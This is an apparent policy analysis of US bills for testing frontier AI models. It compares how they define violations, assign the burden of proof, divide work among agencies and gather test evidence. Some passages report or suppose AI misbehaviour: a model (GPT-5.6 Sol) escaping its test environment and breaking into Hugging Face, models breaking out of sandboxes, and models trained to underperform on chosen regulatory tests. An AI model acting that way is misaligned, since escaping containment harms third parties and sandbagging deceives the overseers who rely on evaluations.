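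Anthropic would borrow California's definition and focus on the four dangers in its framework, including automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act doesn't list automated research, so a model that designed its own successor would fall under the July definition only if doing so created a foreseeable risk of one of the listed harms.

Both definitions also require the risk to be "foreseeable and material", and lawyers will have plenty of room to dispute whether it was when a model does something new. Details like these can delay bills as well as court cases. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

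### Missed procedures, false statements and failed standards

A developer can violate a testing law by skipping a required step, such as running a test, hiring an auditor or filing a report. A regulator can usually prove this by showing that the deadline has passed and the required records are missing.

Some procedural duties still depend on terms that are hard to define. The July FRONTIER Act requires a report within 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe it has lost control of a model, but it doesn't define loss of control. If a model breaks out of a test environment for a minute and does nothing, one company might report it while another might call it a bug. Anthropic would require a report of lost control only if someone died or suffered bodily injury, and would allow 15 days. That rule is clearer but much less useful as a warning. According to the Institute for Security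 and Technology, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

A false statement takes more work to prove. If a developer's report describes a model as useless for biological weapons but its own scientists have recorded a successful run, the regulator has to find the record and show that the company knew about it. The FRONTIER Act bans knowingly false or misleading statements in the reports that accompany a release, but excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. Separate penalties apply to lying in a registration or in a response to an IVO. Anthropic's ban is wider and covers statements about required evaluations, disclosures and compliance with the safety framework.

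Failing a safety standard is a different kind of violation, because a developer can run every test, report the results honestly, and still release a model that is too dangerous. This violation matters most, since honest reporting does not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. It is also the hardest to prove, because the regulator has to show what people could do with the model before they have used it. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe.

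### FRONTIER's balance of benefits and risks

The July FRONTIER Act contains a safety standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 percent chance that it will contribute to an attack that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million a life, which is close to the figures US agencies use, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100,000 × $10 million, or $10 billion. The benefits are larger, so the model passes. Another assessor puts the chance at 10 percent, gets an expected loss of $100 billion, and fails the model. Nobody has the evidence to say which assessor is right, because such attacks have not happened often enough to establish a rate.

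The formula would be questionable even with perfect numbers. It lets a more useful model be more dangerous. It also compares total benefits with total risk, so once a model has passed, the developer has no reason to reduce the risk further. In the first assessor's version, a safeguard that cost $100 million and halved the risk would save $5 billion in expected losses, but the standard would not require it. A standard that required every precaution worth its cost would be stricter and no harder to calculate.

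The July bill sets no penalty for missing this standard. If an IVO reports that a developer falls short, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO gives its opinion of that answer within another seven days, and the Under Secretary gets a report. The developer owes a penalty for skipping one of these steps, but not for leaving the danger in place. The IVO, however, can lose its licence if it fails to catch the problem. The government's only other tool is the emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

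A determined regulator might narrow this gap. Large developers must comply with their own safety frameworks, and the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for them. A rule could require each framework to include a promise not to release a model above a specified level of risk, which would make breaking the promise a violation. A developer would challenge the rule, because the bill mostly requires frameworks to describe how a company makes its decisions.

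As the bill stands, nobody has to prove that a model is acceptable. If the evidence is inconclusive, the IVO notes the limits of its assessment and the developer can continue. Trahan's December revision adds a power to block models but still sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Anthropic's closed list

Anthropic's framework avoids much of the argument about risk by offering, as one option, a list of four violations:

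1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The independent evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The list of violations is closed because a companion safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The agency would have a light burden of proof. For the fourth violation, it would only have to show that a report contains the finding, and the evaluator would be responsible for assessing the biology.

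This protects developers from an official with a grudge, which is an understandable aim after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But it makes enforcement depend heavily on the evaluator's wording. If the report concludes that the evaluator could not rule out a significant risk, there is no finding and so no violation. The agency could still act if the doubt came from a lack of time or access, but not if it came from the limits of the science. Nor could it act if government scientists found a danger that the evaluator had missed. Developers also have good reason to avoid the word "significant" in their own risk assessments, because those assessments can count against them.

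Anthropic presents these as choices that lawmakers can combine, so they could keep the list and add a fifth violation for findings by a government laboratory. But in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the leaked October text of the company's later draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

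### Government standards and limits on growth

In a September letter, ARI and its coalition partners asked Congress to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. The December 2 discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act takes this approach, and Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promises civil penalties for violations.

With a government standard, officials, companies and scientists would have the hardest argument while the agency was writing the standard, and a later case would only have to establish whether a model met it. The standard's wording would also determine who has the burden of proof. If the rule prohibits a model from giving substantial help with a biological weapon, the regulator has to show that the model gives such help, and an inconclusive result favors the developer. If the rule requires the developer to show that its model gives no such help, an inconclusive result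 keeps the model off the market. Rep. Maloy's remark that companies should show they have done their homework suggests the stricter version, but a sponsor's remark doesn't bind the agency.

Detailed standards become outdated, especially if the agency has to consult the public before each change. Vague ones last longer but leave room for dispute about what they mean. In September, Stan reported that Senate negotiators had included one of these vaguer standards, a duty of care for AI companies, in their draft. A duty of care normally requires a company to take the precautions that a reasonable company would take. The agency doesn't have to revise it as the technology changes, but in a field with about five leading companies, "reasonable" may just mean whatever the other four do.

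To enforce the SAFE draft's limit on how fast a developer's models become more capable, the regulator would have to show that the latest model had improved too much, not that any particular model was dangerous. But there is no single scale of capability. A model might double its score on a coding test and barely improve on a biology test, and a developer could train it to do badly on whichever test the regulator had chosen. If the results conflicted, the regulator would struggle to prove a violation.

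### Approval before release or action afterwards

Schiff's MONITOR Act, as he introduced it on December 3, puts the burden of proof on the developer by requiring approval. When a developer needs a licence, inconclusive evidence normally means it doesn't get one, whereas a regulator that acts after release has to prove its case while customers keep using the model.

Several bills resemble licensing but stop short of it. The Secure AI Act of Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the developer would not need approval or have to fix anything. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is closer to compulsory cooperation because it sets no threshold for passing, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced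 AI systems going to market* (2025) describes it as barring release until a system meets safety criteria. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, goes much further. It would pause the most advanced development until a new department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval for deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

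The best argument for requiring approval in advance is that some releases are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no court order will get them back. The usual argument against it is delay. A less obvious problem is that a licensing agency will tend to ask for more tests, because its officials will face a congressional hearing if they approve a model that later kills people, but not if they delay one that would have discovered a medicine.

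The state of the science makes it unusually important who bears the burden of proof. If nobody can say when a model has been tested enough, an agency could refuse every model when developers have to prove safety, but could stop hardly any when it has to prove danger itself. A workable licence would have to require something a developer can show, such as passing a fixed set of tests with named safeguards in place. Some dangerous models would still get licences, so the government would also need the power to act after granting them.

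It seems sensible to vary the burden of proof with how reversible the release is. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could have to prove its case first. The government could accept more doubt, and monitor the results, when a model runs only on the developer's own computers and the developer can switch it off.

### Models that never leave the company

A requirement to get a licence before release doesn't cover a model that the developer never releases. The company could use the model internally for a year to write code, run experiments and design its successor without applying for a licence.

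The July FRONTIER Act partly covers internal use. Large developers must send the Under Secretary a summary of its risks, normally every three months, and the IVO's assessment of a very large developer includes it. But the bill defines deployment as giving a model to a third party, so a developer that only uses a model internally never has to publish the report required at release. The invented research lab, with its $4.5 billion and no revenue, could run one of the most powerful models in the world and have no obligations to the government until it had a serious incident. Anthropic's risk reports would cover an internal model if it were substantially riskier than the ones on sale. The SAFE draft is the strictest, because it requires testing before internal use as well as before release.

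A rule that covers internal use would also need to define when that use begins. Developers have to run a model to test it, often before training ends. An engineer who uses a half-trained model to fix a bug in its own training code is both developing the model and using it. A clearer trigger might be the first time a developer lets a model act on the company's other systems without a person approving each step, because from then on a mistake can spread beyond the test.

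## Dividing the work between a lead regulator and technical agencies

A testing law creates at least seven jobs: writing the rules, testing the models, licensing private assessors, receiving incident reports, finding violations, suing the developers responsible and ordering a pause in an emergency. These jobs need different people. A biologist who can tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work is rarely the best person to defend a fine in court, and a good litigator is not an obvious choice to decide whether to switch off a product that millions of people use.

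Legislators usually name a lead regulator to make the rules and start enforcement. They leave the science to technical agencies, which test models or give advice but may have no power to impose penalties.

The table shows the main assignments in five proposals. The entries for SAFE and MONITOR come from Hashim and colleagues. A dash does not mean that nobody would do the job.

| Job | FRONTIER Act (July version) | SAFE AI Act (December 2 draft) | MONITOR Act (December 3) | Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Lieu-Moran bill (July) |
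|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write rules | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | New Commerce regulator; CAISI can limit growth in capabilities | New Commerce regulator | Energy Department | — |
| Test models | Developers; IVOs assess the largest | Government evaluators inside companies | IVOs | Energy Department | — |
| License assessors | Under Secretary | — | — | — | — |
| Receive incident reports | Under Secretary, with copies to participating states | — | — | — | — |
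| Find violations | Auditors and IVOs report problems; a court decides | — | — | — | — |
| Sue | Attorney General and participating state attorneys general | — | — | — | — |
| Order a pause or block a model | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Government can refuse approval | Developers outside the testing programme may not deploy | Homeland Security Department |

The Lieu-Moran bill is the narrowest. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill followed a hack that began, according to Rep. Lieu's office, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Homeland Security is a sensible choice for that kind of event because it contains the government's main civilian cyber defense agency, but it is a less obvious choice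 for a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

### How the July FRONTIER Act divides the work

The July FRONTIER Act is the best example because its text assigns nearly all of these jobs. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of her revised version on November 19. The revised version keeps the regulator and the IVOs.

The July U.S. House of Representatives text assigns most of the routine work to the new Under Secretary. Besides the licensing rules for IVOs, this official must write rules within 180 days on what a safety framework must contain and which model changes are large enough to need a new risk assessment. The public can comment on each rule first. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls this rulemaking power "narrow". The Under Secretary can also convene expert panels on particular risks, such as biological weapons, to advise on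 licences.

Developers and members of the public send confidential incident reports to the same office. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer. If the developer is "very large", the Under Secretary can then order a new assessment at any time. The bill gives no similar power over smaller developers, so an alarming report from one of them might lead to no action unless the danger were serious enough for an emergency order.

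The Under Secretary cannot fine anyone. Only the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports, can sue for a penalty. State enforcement is useful if the Attorney General is friendly to the industry and reluctant to sue, although the Attorney General can suspend a state's case by filing one over the same violations.

This split would give the lawyers who decide whether to sue a developer for violating its safety framework less evidence than the regulator has. A developer that redacts parts of its yearly compliance audit must send the Under Secretary a full copy, but the Attorney General gets only the redacted one. The bill also allows IVOs to refer violations to the Attorney General but doesn't require the Under Secretary to do so. Adding one sentence to the bill that requires the Under Secretary to send the Attorney General the full audit whenever it shows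 a likely violation would fix both problems.

The Secretary of Commerce has the authority to order pauses. If an IVO concludes that a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within three days, but it has seven days to send its written report to the Under Secretary. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before acting, and the Under Secretary may not have seen the evidence by then. A pause order takes effect as soon as the government serves it on the developer.

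### Consultation without a veto

The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before ordering a pause and before deciding whether to lift one, but can go ahead even if the Under Secretary disagrees. The July bill makes this explicit.

There are good reasons not to give the Under Secretary a veto. If both officials had to agree, they could deadlock, and in an emergency the model would keep running while they did. Congress also knows whom to blame when one official decides. The Senate confirms the Secretary, but the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, so a veto would let an official whom no elected person had approved overrule one whom the Senate had. An Under Secretary who hoped for a job at an AI company could also use a veto to win the company's favor.

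The drawback is that a Secretary can pause a model that the department's own experts think is safe. After the export-control letter of June 12, outsiders could not tell whether government scientists had supported it. The July bill would improve on this by requiring a written finding for a final order. But its consultation clause doesn't require the Under Secretary to give advice in writing, so a judge might never learn that the Under Secretary had objected. The Secretary also has to prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published relevant methods, which gives a Secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish any.

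A Secretary can also ignore an expert who asks for a pause. This might be the more dangerous mistake, and a veto would not prevent it, because a veto can only stop an order. A veto would be weak protection anyway, since the bill gives the Under Secretary no fixed term and an official who appoints a subordinate can normally dismiss them.

A duty to reply would work better than a veto. The Under Secretary or CAISI could make a formal written recommendation for or against a pause, and the Secretary would have to answer it in writing within, say, two days. Congress and the reviewing court would get both documents. The Secretary could still act first in a real emergency. Transport law has a similar rule. When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons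 for any refusal.

### CAISI, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, and has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. This work has given it relationships with the companies and experience testing general-purpose models that few other parts of the government can match.

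CAISI's weaknesses are its size and its legal position. No statute requires the center to exist, so a Secretary can rename, shrink or close it. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have written CAISI into law, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. FedScoop reported that the draft authorized $100 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2029. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explained that CAISI would also have received accident reports and licensed the IVOs.

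The July bill gave those two jobs to the Under Secretary instead. A separate bill from Obernolte would put CAISI into law, and the House Science Committee advanced it on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Separating the regulator from the tester is reasonable, but doing it in two bills means Congress could pass one without the other. A regulator without CAISI would have to trust the IVOs on almost everything.

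The SAFE draft takes the opposite approach, since its limits on capability growth would turn CAISI into something close to a regulator. People who understand the tests would set the limits, but companies could no longer talk to CAISI without fearing an order. That loss matters less under SAFE than it would today, because the draft puts government evaluators inside the companies whether or not the companies want to talk.

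The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have large supercomputers and staff with security clearances, and three of them design and maintain US nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the right answers, which are mostly classified. A private assessor without cleared staff could not write the questions. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's case for using the department is strongest for these tests. The case for sending it every other test is weaker, because the laboratories have no special knowledge of, for instance, how a chatbot deceives the people monitoring it.

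Intelligence agencies know which governments and groups are trying to misuse AI and how skilled they are. Without that knowledge, a tester can measure what a model does but has to guess how much difference the model would make to a real attacker. The June executive order relies heavily on this expertise. It works through the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury, the Pentagon and two civilian cyber offices, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy*.

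Intelligence agencies are poorly suited to leading a regulatory scheme. They work in secret, so a developer would struggle to challenge their findings and other developers would learn nothing from them. The NSA also exploits software flaws to spy on foreign governments, which gives it an interest in models that are good at finding such flaws. And it is part of the Defense Department, which would have a conflict of interest in regulating AI companies because it is also a customer seeking better terms from them. In February, the department's head threatened one of these companies over a contract.

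Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Trump's order as saying the problem needs "coordinated action across executive departments and agencies". Coordination is needed, but among five agencies it can leave nobody responsible for the answer. CAISI should probably run the tests and deal with the developer, while the laboratories handle nuclear and other classified questions and the intelligence agencies supply information about attackers. The developer would then send its model to one place, and the regulator would get one report.

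Governments must also choose between these agencies and private assessors. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, favored a federal testing role in the principles she released in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, and that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. That argument seems right for the next few years, but it gets weaker if the number of developers grows, since private assessors can expand faster than a government agency.

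### The UK's tester without regulatory power

Britain's AI Security Institute is a purely technical agency. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release, and publishes some of the results. It makes no rules, cannot fine anyone and does not certify models as safe. If it finds a serious problem, it tells the developer, who decides what to do.

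Companies have less to lose by showing an unfinished model to an institute that cannot punish them. The institute's scientists can also report that a test was inconclusive without having to make a legal decision based on it. And because the institute didn't need an act of Parliament, it could start work quickly.

But the institute's testing depends on the companies' consent. A developer can refuse access, offer it too late to matter, or release the model while the testers are still working. The institute's record shows that a government can build a capable testing body in a couple of years. Because the institute has never had the power to block a release, its record is much weaker evidence of whether such a body can stop a dangerous one.

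A US version could keep testing and enforcement in separate agencies but legally require developers to give CAISI access, rather than relying on their consent. CAISI would send its findings to a regulator that could act on them. Companies would be more guarded with CAISI than they are now with a tester that has no link to a regulator. That is a real loss, but it is probably worth accepting because a voluntary scheme can't reach the least cooperative developer.

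### Promoting an industry and policing it

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage companies to build nuclear reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe, and these duties conflicted. In 1972 and 1973 it held long hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core, and several of its own experts and laboratory scientists testified that they doubted the rules it had adopted. Critics had argued for years that the commission was too close to the industry to regulate it, and the hearings strengthened their case.

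In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and divided its work between two agencies. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. Research and promotion went to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department three years later. Congress also gave the regulator its own research office so that it would not have to rely on the agency promoting nuclear power for its science.

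The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put AI testing in the Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear power. The department also promotes AI. In November 2025 Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, in which several leading developers take part. Officials who need those companies for the programme may hesitate to fail their models in testing.

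Commerce has a similar conflict. Its general purpose is to help American business, and since July 2025 it has run a programme to promote exports of American AI. Under the July FRONTIER Act and the SAFE draft, the Secretary who promotes American models abroad would also decide whether to pause them. The conflict is milder than the old commission's, because Commerce doesn't develop AI models, while the commission had spent years developing reactors. The department hasn't been especially lenient either, as its treatment of Anthropic in June showed, but the June letter was about foreigners getting access to a model. A Secretary might be slower to pause a model that mainly endangered Americans if its main rival was Chinese.

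Separating safety regulation from promotion doesn't fully solve the problem. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission still found traces of the old promotional attitude at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had inherited its staff and habits from the Atomic Energy Commission after Congress abolished it. More recently, the complaint has been that the regulator is too restrictive, since an agency whose only job is safety gets no credit for the useful things it allows. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

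For AI, a completely new agency would also take time to set up, and the models would change while it was hiring. A regulator inside Commerce could start sooner. Congress could reduce the conflict by keeping the Under Secretary out of export promotion and by giving CAISI a budget that the promotional offices did not control.

### Letting someone else investigate accidents

In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules, certifies aircraft, runs air traffic control and fines airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, and a 1974 law made it fully independent, because an investigator must be free to conclude that the regulator made a mistake. The NTSB can't change a rule or fine anyone, so its influence comes from its reports and the FAA's duty to respond to them.

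The July FRONTIER Act has no such investigator. After an escape like GPT-5.6 Sol's, a very large developer would have to report the loss of control to the Under Secretary, who could order a new assessment from an IVO. But this might be the same IVO that missed the weakness in the test environment, and the Under Secretary would have licensed it after finding every part of its plan adequate. Both would have an interest in concluding that nobody could have foreseen the escape.

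An independent board could investigate everyone involved, including the regulator. Unlike the NTSB, which investigates public crashes, the board would depend on developers' willingness to report incidents, since AI incidents often aren't public. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident reportable under the July bill require no harm. A company can keep these near misses quiet.

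Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, because they were reluctant to report their own errors to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names and passes on the lessons, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. The July bill, by contrast, sends AI incident reports to the lead regulator and lets state attorneys general opt in to receive copies. This helps enforcement, but it gives developers a reason to decide that a doubtful incident wasn't a loss of control.

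NASA's approach would be difficult to copy exactly because there are only about five frontier developers, so a report about a model would be easy to trace. The people who can stop an ongoing danger also need to know about it. A compromise would be to send reports of serious incidents to the regulator at once and let engineers report minor ones to CAISI, with some protection from penalties for honest mistakes. A small investigation board could handle the few serious cases each year with far fewer than the NTSB's roughly 400 staff.

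### Staff, pay and money

All of these arrangements depend on experts whom AI companies also want to hire. The normal federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and a leading developer may pay an experienced researcher several times that. Congress has addressed this problem in finance by letting some regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, use higher pay scales. Britain's institute has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service pay, and has attracted senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

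A government team covering five developers would cost about $40 million a year, assuming 20 evaluators per developer at $400,000 each, including overheads. That is less than half of the $100 million that the June draft authorized for CAISI, although computing power would add to the cost. Hiring 100 evaluators would be harder than funding them, especially if they needed security clearances.

The July FRONTIER Act avoids part of the problem by using IVOs, which can pay market salaries and charge the developers. But the Under Secretary still needs staff skilled enough to recognize a weak testing plan. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them, so the money for staff to oversee IVOs and read incident reports would have to come from somewhere else. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the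 companies it regulates. Companies that spend billions on AI could easily afford a similar fee, which would make the regulator less dependent on annual budget negotiations.

Almost everyone qualified to evaluate a frontier model has worked for one of a handful of companies or might want to, a problem that higher pay would not solve. The July bill requires IVOs to check their own staff for conflicts of interest. The regulator's staff will need rules at least as strict, such as a waiting period before they join a company whose model they have evaluated. Too long a wait would put off good candidates, so about a year may be the practical limit.

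### Independence from the president

Congress has traditionally protected some regulators from political pressure by putting them under a group of commissioners who serve fixed terms and whom the president can dismiss only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds for removal set out in law. The Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, and most of the justices seemed to favor the president at the argument in December 2025. In 2025 Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the vice chair of the National Transportation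 Safety Board, two of the agencies that people usually suggest as models for AI regulation. It would be unwise to design an AI regulator that works only if the president can't dismiss its leaders.

A commission has other advantages that don't depend on removal. Members from both parties can publish dissents, and a majority has to agree before the agency acts. But a five-member vote is a slow way to stop a model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had this problem at Three Mile Island, and a 1980 reorganization gave its chairman sole authority over emergencies at particular plants. The July FRONTIER Act similarly gives a single official the power to order pauses.

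The bill does nothing to protect the Under Secretary from political pressure, and the Under Secretary answers to the president through the Secretary. A president who was angry with one developer could press for a pause on weak evidence, and a president who was close to another could block action on a bad test result.

Congress can make it harder to manipulate tests or suppress findings without limiting the president's power to dismiss anyone. It could require CAISI to publish its test methods before using them and to send its findings to the congressional committees and the Secretary at the same time, with a classified annex where necessary. A president could still dismiss the scientist who signed the findings, but Congress would already have them.

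## Getting reliable test evidence from AI companies

Nearly all the evidence an agency can use to assess a frontier model starts out inside the company that built it. In a hypothetical case, a developer's biologists test a new model before release by asking it 200 questions about making a pathogen. With its safeguards on, the model gives usable help with 12 of them, but the developer's public report says that the model refuses such requests.

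The July FRONTIER Act requires that report to include the results of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and bans knowingly false statements about them. The developer has probably broken the law, but the regulator has to find out about the test and then prove what happened.

### From the laboratory to the enforcement file

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an IVO can ask a very large developer for unredacted records and for access to its staff and systems. The Under Secretary has much weaker powers. The bill's reporting and verification sections let the Under Secretary read the IVO's full report and supporting materials and order another assessment, but they include no general power to demand a company's documents, enter its offices or question its employees. So if the IVO never asked for the biology results, the government would probably never see them.

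The Attorney General could demand documents and sworn testimony after filing a lawsuit, but would need some evidence to file one. The Federal Trade Commission can gather evidence before a lawsuit by issuing civil investigative demands, which are written orders to produce documents or answer questions. An AI regulator needs the same power, along with the power to inspect companies. At a software company, an inspection would mostly mean sitting at a company computer, searching the test logs and running the model. This is safer than letting the government demand the model weights, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate does, because every extra copy of the weights creates another opportunity for theft.

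Investigators also have to interview the people who ran the test. Those people need protection from dismissal, because a biologist fired by one of the roughly five frontier developers has few similar employers to turn to. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In their September letter to the Senate, ARI and its partners cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" from the summer of 2026. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who saw the 12 answers might not qualify.

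Employees could use the July bill's confidential channel to report safety incidents such as stolen weights or loss of control, but a worrying test result would not count. The Under Secretary also has no duty to read submissions from the public.

The regulator then needs to know how the test was run. The developer might truthfully say that the 12 answers came from an earlier version of the model, or that the testers gave it tools that customers don't have. The file should record the exact version, the safeguards in force, the questions, the number of attempts at each one and how the biologists decided that an answer was usable. The questions should stay secret, because a developer could train its next model on them and a criminal could learn from them.

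Tests should also be repeatable. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but its recordkeeping clause covers reports and supporting materials, not the model, so a developer could delete the version its staff had tested. Keeping that version would cost almost nothing, because a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

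Very large developers and IVOs must keep the full reports and supporting materials for five years, but the penalty clause seems to contain a lettering mistake. It covers violations of subsection (k), which only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and gives developers nothing to violate. It omits (l), on recordkeeping, and (n), which entitles the Under Secretary and the Attorney General to see unredacted reports. A court could still order a developer to comply with both, but it couldn't recover records the developer had already deleted.

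At least every six months, the IVO must send an assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A senior member of the IVO signs it to certify that it omits nothing material. The developer publishes a redacted copy. If an official thinks the redactions go too far, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review them and can read the full report in private. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. These rules protect trade secrets fairly well without hiding the evidence from the regulator.

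The rules for the separate yearly compliance audit are worse, because a developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or copy anything. An auditor who testified two years later would have to rely on memory. The developer could instead keep the documents on its own premises and give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

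The developer's reply also becomes evidence. Within 30 days of receiving an assessment report, the developer must send the Under Secretary the IVO's main findings and the IVO's opinion of the developer's planned corrections. The developer can use this reply to point out errors, for instance that a textbook contains the same information as the 12 answers. The reply also commits the developer to one account of events, so if it writes that it has fixed a fault, it will find it harder to tell a court later that it never knew of one.

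An IVO judges whether a developer's precautions are adequate overall, but government staff have to show that the developer broke a particular rule. In the invented case, they would need the test log, the saved model, the published report and an email or similar record showing that whoever approved the report had seen the result. The email or its equivalent is probably the hardest to get and the most important, because the bill bans only knowing falsehoods and no test of a model can show what an executive knew.

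### Private assessors with a licence to lose

To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary's rules must require it to disclose its funding and check its staff for conflicts of interest. But the very large developer retains the IVO and presumably pays it. The July bill prohibits yearly auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars any payment that depends on the audit's results. It leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the regulator. Anthropic's draft bill would also let developers pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny.

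The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO loses its independence, seriously departs from its testing plan or uses obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report their doubts. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, favours combining competing assessors with revocable licences because the methods can improve without a new law.

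The threat is less convincing in a small market. If there were only three IVOs and the Under Secretary closed one, its clients would have to move to the other two, which might not have enough staff to take them on, so an official could easily give the IVO another chance. The July bill does at least require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence.

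An IVO faces few other penalties, because a licensed one can be sued over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed only if its willful misconduct resulted in death or serious injury. The victim must prove this with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A company that lost $2 billion of property in an AI-run cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied. Some immunity is probably necessary, since no small firm could insure itself against a disaster of that size. But liability up to a fixed limit, perhaps several times the IVO's fee, would be insurable and would still punish carelessness.

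An IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the 72 hours begin only when the IVO decides that the risk exists. An IVO could therefore spend three weeks discussing an alarming result without missing the deadline. Under Anthropic's draft, the 72-hour period begins when the evaluators complete their assessment, which is easier to date but could be even later. A better rule would require immediate notice of any result above a level fixed in advance, with the analysis to follow.

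### Government evaluators and embedded evaluators

ARI thinks the government should do the assessments at first and gradually hand them over to private firms if a market develops. The government evaluators in the December 2 draft of the SAFE AI Act would not depend on the developer for income, and they could use information that private firms can't get. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the government's unique advantages. An official who watched a test could also testify about it directly, whereas a regulator relying on an IVO would have to defend the IVO's work.

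The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and moves them after at most seven years so they don't become too friendly with the operator. AI evaluators would need a similar rule, probably with a shorter limit.

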